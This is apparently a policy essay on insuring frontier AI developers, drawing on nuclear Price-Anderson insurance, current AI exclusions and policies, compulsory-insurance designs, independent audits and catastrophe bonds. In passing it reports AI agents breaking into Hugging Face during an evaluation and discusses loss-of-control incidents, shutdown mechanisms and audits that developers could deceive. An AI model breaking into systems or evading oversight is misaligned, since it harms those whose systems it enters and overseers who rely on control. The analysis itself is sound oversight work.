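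The NRC probably deserves most of the credit for forcing bad operators to change, and INPO for finding management faults that a rulebook would miss. The insurers seem to have added useful inspections and some financial pressure, mostly through NEIL. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the agency has proposed rewriting its licensing and oversight rules, after a presidential order to encourage new reactors. If federal oversight becomes lighter, INPO and the insurers will have to do more of this work themselves, which may make it easier to judge how much each contributes.

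### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Estimates of its value vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) put it at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after the 1988 increase in the cap. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) recalculated it as about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

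The size of the subsidy depends heavily on the chance of a very large accident. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years. That figure presumably covers the whole fleet of 94 reactors, which would mean core damage happens about once every 19,000 reactor-years. If one such accident in ten cost the public $100 billion, and the cap left $83.7 billion of that unpaid, the subsidy would be worth roughly $445,000 per reactor per year. If half of them were that bad, it would be worth $2.2 million. The lower published estimates are therefore easy to reproduce, but there have been too few such accidents to rule out a higher one.

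Defenders answer that the Act gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers, and that victims might get less money, or get it later, through ordinary lawsuits. They have a good point about the amount, because an operator that owed $100 billion would go bankrupt and could never pay much of the liability that the cap removes. Under ordinary tort law, the owners of the other 94 reactors would owe nothing, while Price-Anderson makes them contribute up to $15.6 billion together.

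This defence works better for large reactors than for small ones. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance and does not join the shared layer. The government pays claims above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million, the same cap as in 1957. Several companies want to build small reactors, so federal money could again support a new generation of the technology. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Act for only ten years because new designs were coming, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it for 40 years, to the end of 2065. The industry still considers the cap necessary for building reactors in the United States.

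### What is different about AI

Reddy argues that insurers could model reactors because designs were fairly stable, physics limited how they could fail, and past incidents provided data. Frontier models have none of these advantages. This matters less for a first policy than for later ones, since insurers in 1957 also had hardly any data and coped by selling only $60 million of cover. Nearly all American power reactors belong to two basic types and run for decades, so finding a fault at one plant can help engineers at many others. An AI developer may replace its model within a year, before its insurer has learned much from the old one. Price-Anderson also changes slowly. Insurers took ten years after 1979 to raise the policy limit, and another 14 to raise it again.

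Harm from a reactor starts at a known place. For some smaller reactors, the NRC sets the required insurance by counting the people nearby, with less weight for those who live farther away. A formula like this would not work for a model that people use all over the world, or for stolen weights that a criminal runs on someone else's computers. Radiation can also be measured and traced to its source. If a model contributed to a biological attack through several intermediaries, Reddy notes, the causal chain would be much harder to prove, and channelling claims to the developer would not help a victim who could not identify the model.

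There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five of them had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. A careless developer would then bear a larger share of the loss than a careless reactor owner does, and its rivals would have a strong reason to watch it. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and each would be reluctant to let the other's engineers spend two weeks examining an unreleased model. Most electric utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another.

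The largest difference from frontier AI is that a company needs a licence from a federal regulator, the NRC, to run a reactor, and can keep the licence only if it proves that it is insured. The NRC's inspectors can find a danger that the insurers missed, and the agency can shut a plant whose owner ignores warnings, as it did at Peach Bottom. No federal agency licenses frontier models or checks that their developers are insured, so a developer could keep selling its model even if its insurer withdrew its policy after a bad inspection.

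## What insurance AI companies can buy today

Frontier developers do not have to carry insurance, so the coverage they and their customers carry depends on what insurers will sell and whether anyone asks to see a policy.

### Older policies that might pay

Most businesses that use AI rely on policies that insurers designed before chatbots were common. Three kinds are most likely to pay for an AI loss. General liability insurance covers injury, property damage and some harms from published words, such as defamation. It might pay if a shop's chatbot gives a customer bad instructions for fitting a cooker and the kitchen burns down. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers a technology company whose product or service fails and costs a client money, for example because its AI agent deleted the client's orders. Cyber insurance may pay after a cyberattack, whether or not the attacker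 used AI.

Insurance wording meant for people does not always fit AI agents. CSIS describes advice to corporate security chiefs to check how their cyber and errors and omissions (E&O) policies define a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover losses from an agent that misuses its access.

CSIS also reproduces an analysis, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, which CSIS treats as an illustration of the industry's retreat. The count alone is a poor measure of the gaps in coverage, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. If exactly one policy covered each of the 14 risks, 98 combinations would still be excluded. It matters more that some of the risks are not covered by any of the eight policies.

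Ordinary policies usually leave out the largest catastrophes. General liability policies exclude harm from war, and insurers normally add a nuclear exclusion because the reactor owners' pool covers that risk. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of power grids, telephone networks and other infrastructure that the policyholder does not control. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of specialist insurers, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If a hostile government used a stolen model to shut down a power grid, both the infrastructure exclusion and the state-backed attack exclusion could apply to the developer's claim on its cyber policy.

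Courts do not always enforce such exclusions. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023. They settled with Merck in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

### Silent cover

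A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an AI loss. Insurers call this silent cover, and it worries them because they carry the risk without charging for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents falls under silent cover, and CSIS gives the report's estimate as more than 90 percent. AIUC, the AI insurance start-up, led the report. Its co-authors include staff of Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, all of which could earn money if businesses bought separate AI policies. Lockton Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), likewise concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not price AI risk.

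Insurers could cover a steady stream of unexpected claims by raising premiums each year. They worry more about thousands of claims arriving at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports Aon's Kevin Kalinich as saying that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not one mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Three providers supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, by Trout and colleagues' count. If a faulty update led to a $1 million claim at each of 10,000 businesses, the total would be $10 billion. An insurer that had never asked which models its customers used could not know how much it would owe.

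Relying on a policy that doesn't mention AI is risky for the policyholder too. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Those claims were not about chatbots, but a company that relies on such a policy for an AI loss could also find that its insurers don't have to defend it.

### The exclusions

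In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI. Mosaic, another insurer, told the newspaper that AI models were too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press.

Berkley's proposed wording was especially broad. It would remove cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that merely incorporate it. CSIS points out that under this wording a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion immediately and wanted the option of using it later.

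Standard wording for excluding generative AI followed on January 1, 2026. The data company Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office, which writes the policy language that most US commercial insurers use. Its form CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage and advertising harms caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. The narrower CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation by a chatbot. Under that form, the shop's insurer might still pay for the kitchen fire. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also considering exclusions for AI agents.

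Insurers quickly obtained these exclusions but have apparently been slower to use them. More than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and *The Information* reported in April 2026 that state commissioners had approved over 80 percent of the requests. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a Bloomberg Law article from a law firm that advises policyholders, cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. The article still describes the rollout as "limited".

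The 2,369 filings average about 48 per state, roughly the number expected if most of the 60 groups had filed once in every state. A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so none of these figures measures how many businesses have lost cover.

How much cover a business loses also depends on small differences in wording. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output is broader than one limited to claims "for" a particular loss. Some forms also define AI to include "similar automated decision-making systems". An insurer whose policy combines "arising out of" with that definition might refuse a claim over a delivery accident because software had planned the driver's route.

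### Policies written for AI

HSB, the Munich Re subsidiary that began as the Hartford Steam Boiler company, launched a policy for small and medium businesses in March 2026. It covers injury, property damage and advertising harms caused by AI, which are the losses that CG 40 47 excludes. In one of HSB's examples, a customer floods a house by following an appliance installation guide written by a chatbot. AI Central mentions no inspection of the insured business's AI comparable to HSB's boiler inspections.

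To buy insurance from AIUC, a company must be certified against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Outside evaluators test the company's system every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. AIUC benefits commercially when more companies use the standard, but it also has a reason to keep the standard demanding, because weak tests would lead to more claims.

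The table compares these policies with others that AI Central and CSIS describe. An endorsement is an amendment to an existing policy. A dash means neither source gives the detail.

| Policy | Who can buy it | What it covers | Limit | Tests or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSB (March 2026) | Small and medium businesses | Injury, property damage and advertising harms from AI | – | – |
| Munich Re's aiSure (2018) | Businesses with a defined AI system | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | – | Insurer and customer agree on the measure |
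| Armilla | Businesses exposed to AI errors | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million | – |
| Testudo (January 2026) | Medium and large businesses that use generative AI | Lawsuits | – | – |
| AIUC | Companies with AI agents | Failures of those agents | $50 million | AIUC-1 certification and quarterly evaluations |
| AXA XL endorsement (October 2024) | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative models | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | – | – |
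| QBE endorsement | – | Fines under the EU AI Act | – | Proof of compliance with the Act's governance rules |

Other insurers have made smaller changes. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters ask applicants how they govern their use of AI.

Buyers may still find large gaps in coverage. AXA XL's endorsement does not cover businesses that merely use an outside service such as ChatGPT, which make up most of the businesses that need cover. According to the Bloomberg Law article, some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A business could lose that protection if its supplier replaced the model mid-year. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes in its S-1 that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior",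 so an insurer could try to apply this exclusion to almost any claim involving a frontier model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic carry

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). OpenAI had raised about $60 billion from investors and was considering using some of it to pay claims itself.

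Both companies have also reportedly explored setting up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures its owner. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. If a captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer has money at stake and a reason to examine the risk, including how the developer tests its models. Otherwise the developer funds every claim itself, and no outside company gains a reason to look.

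Anthropic's largest known liability is the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors whose books it had allegedly used to train its models. It paid $300 million in 2025 and recorded the other $1.2 billion as a liability at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. This is weak evidence of how insurers would treat an accident, because a dispute over copied books raises different questions of coverage.

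Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also says it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", and that insurers may lack the expertise and capacity to cover a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes both warnings. Companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong, so these passages do not show that any insurer turned Anthropic down. Sellers also reports two more specific disclosures: the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is rising, and the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

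Anthropic can afford to go without much insurance. It has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, although it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Trout considers $20 billion the most a company could insure. Anthropic could pay for a loss of that size from its own funds, and it could not buy enough cover for a much larger one.

The policies on sale are also too small to change a frontier developer's testing. If OpenAI's $300 million policy covered the disaster in the testing example, halving the disaster's 0.1 percent yearly chance would reduce the insurer's expected claims by only 0.0005 × $300 million = $150,000 a year. With a $50 million policy from AIUC, the reduction would be $25,000. Either saving would cover less than 1 percent of the $20 million cost of the tests.

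### Whether insurers can see the risk

CSIS blames the shortage of cover mainly on insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI. A careless business can therefore buy cover at the same price as a careful one, and insurers respond by selling less to both. The Lloyd's Market Association, which surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025, similarly concluded that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI". CSIS recommends independent verification organizations (IVOs) as a remedy. The nonprofit Fathom developed that idea and paid for the CSIS research, so CSIS's diagnosis supports its funder's proposal.

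CSIS also relies on the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which judged generative AI against nine traditional criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three outright. CSIS consistently names two of the three, the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, but it gives the third as the frequency of losses in some places and as their average size in others.

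CSIS argues that losses vary too widely to price, citing a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content. But criminals deliberately deceived Arup's staff, and Anthropic's case concerned how it obtained books. An insurer would price fraud, defamation and copyright separately.

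The diagnosis of missing information fits businesses that use AI better than the companies that build it. A hospital cannot tell its insurer how a supplier trained a model, but the supplier can. CSIS itself observes that specialist cover is easier to underwrite when the customer controls the model. If missing information were the main obstacle, frontier developers should find it easier than their customers to buy large policies, yet OpenAI reportedly obtained only $300 million of cover. Kalinich attributes this mostly to the risk of thousands of linked losses, and better inspections would not remove that risk.

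Insurers still have trouble judging the newest models. Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, argued in June 2026 that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" when releases are restricted and every leading model scores near the top on benchmarks. A developer could partly solve this by giving an underwriter's experts access to its models, but it has little reason to do so for a policy it doesn't need.

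### Developers and the businesses that use their models

Insurers' withdrawal mainly affects businesses that use AI, and developers' contracts leave those businesses with more of the loss. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a company pays OpenAI $60,000 a year for a model and its chatbot causes $2 million of damage. If the company's insurer has excluded AI, the company can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI and must pay the other $1.94 million itself. Several developers make an exception for intellectual property claims and promise to protect their customers against them. The limit does not bind an injured third party, who never signed the contract and can sue the developer directly.

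Even large companies reportedly accept these terms because there are few suppliers of frontier models. These companies' insurers can still influence how they use AI. An insurer might require a person to approve an agent's payments, or ask for certification before it covers a customer-service chatbot. Such requirements would affect developers' sales, and developers may improve reliability to keep cautious customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI over fears of errors and malfunctions. The leaders did not give a lack of insurance as the reason, though in another survey over 90 percent of businesses wanted cover designed for AI.

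This pressure applies to losses that customers' policies would cover, such as a wrong refund or a discriminatory hiring decision. An insurer that covers a shop's chatbot has no financial reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the shop would not be liable for the attack. Trout and colleagues believe businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. For the largest disasters, they think developers may need their own mutual insurer, backed by catastrophe bonds or the government.

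## Designing compulsory insurance around independent safety audits

The insurance that frontier developers buy voluntarily is too small to change how they test their models. A legislature could require much larger policies, and insurers could then insist on an independent safety audit before selling them. Whether this would make developers more careful depends on the details of the law.

### What the law would have to settle

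Legislators who make insurance compulsory must decide which developers have to buy it. Trout would limit the duty to the few developers at the frontier, because insurers inspect a handful of very large customers more closely than thousands of small ones. He suggests that if legislators wanted to include smaller developers, the required cover could rise with a company's level of activity.

The law also has to say when the duty to insure begins. Starting at release would be easiest to enforce, since anyone can see that a model is on sale, but harm can occur without a release. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as training ends, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, not while serving customers. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes annual policies that cover a developer's whole operation instead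 of a single model. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights, or found that a model could do more than its evaluators had tested. Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy.

Annual policies leave a gap when harm appears late. An occurrence policy pays for accidents that happen during the policy year, even if the victim claims much later, while a claims-made policy pays only for claims made during the year. If a developer published weights in 2027 and someone used them in an attack in 2029, neither type would cover the harm unless the developer was still insured in 2029. The law would have to require developers who publish weights to stay insured for as long as people can run the model.

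The law should also list the harms that a policy must cover, because insurers will otherwise exclude the worst ones. Trout would forbid exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and for widespread failures of AI agents. But liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes. If most victims of a payment system collapse have no claim under negligence law, requiring insurers to cover it will not compensate them.

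Trout suggests a policy limit of $2 billion or more. In the testing example, $20 million of extra testing halves a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $50 billion loss. A $2 billion policy would cover only 4 percent of that loss, so the testing would reduce the insurer's expected claims by just $1 million a year. But insurers also charge for uncertainty. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, a hundred times the expected claims without the extra testing. If the insurer lowered the rate to 9 percent because of the tests, the developer would save $20 million, the same amount the tests cost.

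Weil describes this surcharge as a tax on "opacity and misalignment". The surcharge could make discounts large enough to matter, but a developer might also earn a discount by producing reassuring documents without making the model safer.

Finally, the law has to protect victims if the developer deceives its insurer. An insurer would normally refuse to pay if the developer had lied about its testing, which would leave victims without the insurance money. A mandate could require the insurer to pay victims first and then let it recover the money from the developer.

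### When no insurer will cover the model

A law that forbids developers to release a model without insurance would give insurers a veto, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model. This veto would be easier to use than the court order in Anthropic's draft bill, since an insurer could refuse to sell a policy without proving that harm was imminent. If developers had to be insured before training, insurers could stop training runs too.

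Weil accepts part of this. He thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down or change course because it cannot afford the premium. He is right if the premium reflects the expected harm. Suppose a model would earn its developer $150 million a year, benefit nobody else, and cause $50 million in expected harm. Society would gain from its release, but a $200 million premium would prevent it.

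Insurers might also refuse coverage for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a shortage of capital or of staff who understand AI. Trout expects a few insurers that specialize in unusual risks to sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, but coverage would probably become unavailable well before $2 billion. A mandate passed on its own could therefore block every frontier model, including safe ones. Trout thinks halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory".

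If developers must have insurance to release a model, insurers can block a release by refusing cover. Legislators could let every refusal stand, or they could create an insurer of last resort that had to sell to anyone. That insurer could charge a high premium but could not refuse, so a rich developer could pay and release a dangerous model. A better rule might let the insurer of last resort refuse only developers that failed published safety conditions. A refused developer would know what to fix, and a court could review the decision. But someone would have to write the conditions, which is much of what a regulator does.

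### Trout's two designs

Trout compares a mandate that he thinks would achieve very little with one that he would support.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
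| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Who may insure | Any insurer, including the developer's own captive | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |
| Likely result | Several competing insurers | One specialized insurer |

Companies could easily comply with the broad mandate. Insurers would exclude AI from their ordinary policies and sell AI cover separately, which would at least make it clear to businesses what they had bought. The largest developers would insure themselves through pure captives, which cover only their parent company. Even if the law prohibited exclusions for catastrophes, an insurer with $100 million at stake would have little reason to study catastrophic risks. One insurance insider told Trout that the work might go to a dedicated group at best, and at worst to an overworked employee.

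The narrow mandate would require cover that the market does not sell, so Trout would have the government press the industry to create an insurer. Developers could form a mutual, as reactor owners did. If they failed to agree, regulators would set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers must share a risk that none of them wants to cover alone. The mutual would be cheaper for developers because it would return its surplus to them, and it could borrow engineers from one developer to assess another's models. Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, which would give it more reason to pay for safety research.

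The ban on captives is the most debatable part of the design. Alphabet could pay a $2 billion claim without insurance, so the law would make it buy cover mainly to subject it to an outside examination. The government could require an examination directly and spare Alphabet the premium. Trout would answer that a captive does whatever its parent wants, while an outside insurer loses money if it judges the risk badly. He also worries that if the largest companies insured themselves, the few smaller developers still buying cover would face very high premiums.

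A mutual insurer raises a different problem because the developers that own it compete with one another. Four developers on its board could delay a fifth developer's model, or all five could quietly agree not to scrutinise one another closely. Each would lose money if another caused a disaster, which discourages lax scrutiny but not delaying a rival's model. Independent directors and a right of appeal would help.

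Trout also considers whether a compulsory insurer would lobby to weaken its customers' liability. He is not very worried, partly because a study of American tort reform in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign that insurers had influenced it. He is more concerned that a successful private insurer would leave the government without its own expertise.

### What an audit has to see

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an outside auditor would need to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Weil, Trout and several employees of AI testing organizations are among the co-authors, though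 each contributed only to parts of the paper and may not agree with the rest.

A developer can cause harm with a model it never sells, so testing a finished model is not enough. Auditors may therefore need to examine the model's internal workings, how the developer trained it, how the developer allocates computing power, and the records of the developer's safety decisions. They may also need to interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a developer could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises.

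Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
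- AAL-3 would take still less on trust, but it is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- AAL-4, which is also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer submits one model for an audit while its own engineers use a more capable, unreleased one. An AAL-1 audit could describe the first model accurately and miss the second, which an AAL-2 audit should find unless the company actively conceals it. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would therefore be unwise to accept less than AAL-2. Because even an AAL-2 audit could not rule out deception, the insurer would also need contractual penalties for lying and legal protection for whistleblowers.

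Audits also go out of date. A change to a model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals. They would return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to watch for smaller changes. This schedule fits well with Weil's annual policies, since an insurer could reconsider its terms after the same events.

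### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers must pay for oversight by private regulators. The government would license these regulators and hold them to safety outcomes it chooses. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, has argued for a similar system of "private governance" that he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation built around independent verification organizations (IVOs). Supporters of these schemes argue that private experts understand AI better than government agencies do, can update their standards faster, and will improve through competition.

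Weil thinks competition would make independent verification organizations (IVOs) more lenient if developers choose and pay the ones that assess them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a favourable grade, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. A developer could likewise choose the least strict IVO.

Manufacturers also pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their electrical products, and UL remains widely trusted. Weil's explanation is that the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it might injure, so they want an honest test. Customers have less reason to want an honest test of an AI model that might attack somebody else's computers. UL also earned its reputation while working for fire insurers, who lost money when it was wrong.

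The government could withdraw the licence of an IVO that was too lenient. Weil replies that to check the IVOs' judgments, a public body would need the expertise that the government is supposed to lack, but checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing all of them. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to do this checking, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They would also standardize contracts so that developers could not shop for a favourable auditor, make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and look for ways to pay auditors that depend less on the company being audited.

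Weil proposes making insurers responsible for verification. An insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an independent firm that would answer to the insurer instead of the developer. If the insurer covered a dangerous company at a low premium, it would have to pay the claims. He argues that the government could supervise this arrangement without expert knowledge of AI, since it would only have to set the minimum cover and ensure that insurers could pay.

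Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, so part of the conflict would remain. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year and an insurer puts it at 0.2 percent. It charges $4 million a year for a $2 billion policy, a fifth of the expected claims. It will win customers from more careful rivals, and it has a 95 percent chance of going five years without a claim. By then the people who set the price may have collected their bonuses and left. Trout describes a similar suspicion about older policies for slow-developing harms, where underwriters could win business and leave the losses to their successors.

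Capital requirements can reduce this problem. If every insurer had to hold the full $2 billion in capital, its owners would know how much they could lose, and the regulator would not have to estimate the chance of a disaster. With a lower requirement, the regulator would have to estimate that chance, so Weil's claim that the government needs no expertise in AI holds only if insurers hold capital for the whole policy. A monopoly insurer would also stop developers from shopping around to avoid questions they disliked.

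Neither measure helps with losses above the policy limit, because the insurer does not pay them. Weil acknowledges that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect. He expects the precautions that reduce small losses, such as better protection against theft and closer monitoring of agents, to reduce large ones too. Some do, but an insurer could profitably spend its whole inspection budget on preventing ordinary database errors.

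Insurers therefore have better incentives than IVOs to judge losses they would pay for. For a pandemic or a loss of control, an independent auditor chosen by the government and paid from a levy on all developers would probably be more reliable than an insurer or an IVO.

### The audit laws of 2026

In March 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil liability for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but the legislature passed it in August without either protection, and Governor Newsom signed it on September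 9.

Under the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule prevents a developer from buying a pass outright, but the developer can still decline to rehire an IVO that reports problems.

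Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state. According to Mondaq, auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months. In their reports, they must describe any deficiencies and how to correct them, and say whether the company followed its own safety standards.

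Developers that expect a good report now have a reason to commission one, since their lawyers can show a jury that they sought an outside opinion. But victims' lawyers could use the deficiencies listed in a bad report, which gives developers that expect one a reason not to commission it. The voluntary system may therefore attract the companies that need it least. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected to the bill for other reasons, warning that the state might favour particular testing methods too early and create an expectation that companies need an IVO even where another check would suit them better.

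On September 18, Newsom signed an executive order that moved the deadline for the IVO criteria up to May 2027 and the deadline for most of the work on the auditors' registry up to December 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on four possible changes to state law. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that these would require frontier developers to accept an IVO's staff inside their laboratories, have their safety reports independently verified, build an emergency shutdown for their models, and report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model. Five days after signing the order, Newsom named four experts, including Hadfield, to advise on the recommendations, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The order imposed no immediate duty on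 developers, but placing IVOs inside laboratories would make California's voluntary audits compulsory and give auditors much deeper access.

Illinois requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Connecticut chose a pilot programme. Weil reports that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

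None of these measures appears to require insurance. The text of SB 813, Mondaq's summary of AB 1405 and the four proposals in California's executive order include no such requirement. StateScoop mentions only audits in Illinois, and Weil describes only certification in Connecticut. He says Congress would have to amend the FRONTIER Act to connect its audits to insurance. The Act's July version would have stopped states from adding new audit requirements, so a state that adopted compulsory insurance might have to defend it in court if insurers demanded audits before selling a policy.

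Governments could create some demand for insurance without a general mandate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. A developer could still go without such insurance, but it would lose its government contracts.

### Catastrophe bonds

A mandate for $2 billion of cover would leave most of the loss from a very large disaster uninsured. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the losses instead of back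 to the investors.

It is difficult to define the disaster that triggers a bond's payout. Victims may wait years if the bond pays only after a court awards damages. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a set amount of computing power, is faster, but the event may not have hurt anyone. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after a measurable failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability. A bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, but a developer would then have less reason to prevent its own accidents.

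Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. Investors would demand enough to cover that loss, plus four to six times as much for taking an uncertain risk, so a developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. If five large developers each spent $10 million, their combined $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is less than the largest ordinary insurance policies provide, and at most 1 percent of the loss in the testing example. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if participation widened or the law required cover.

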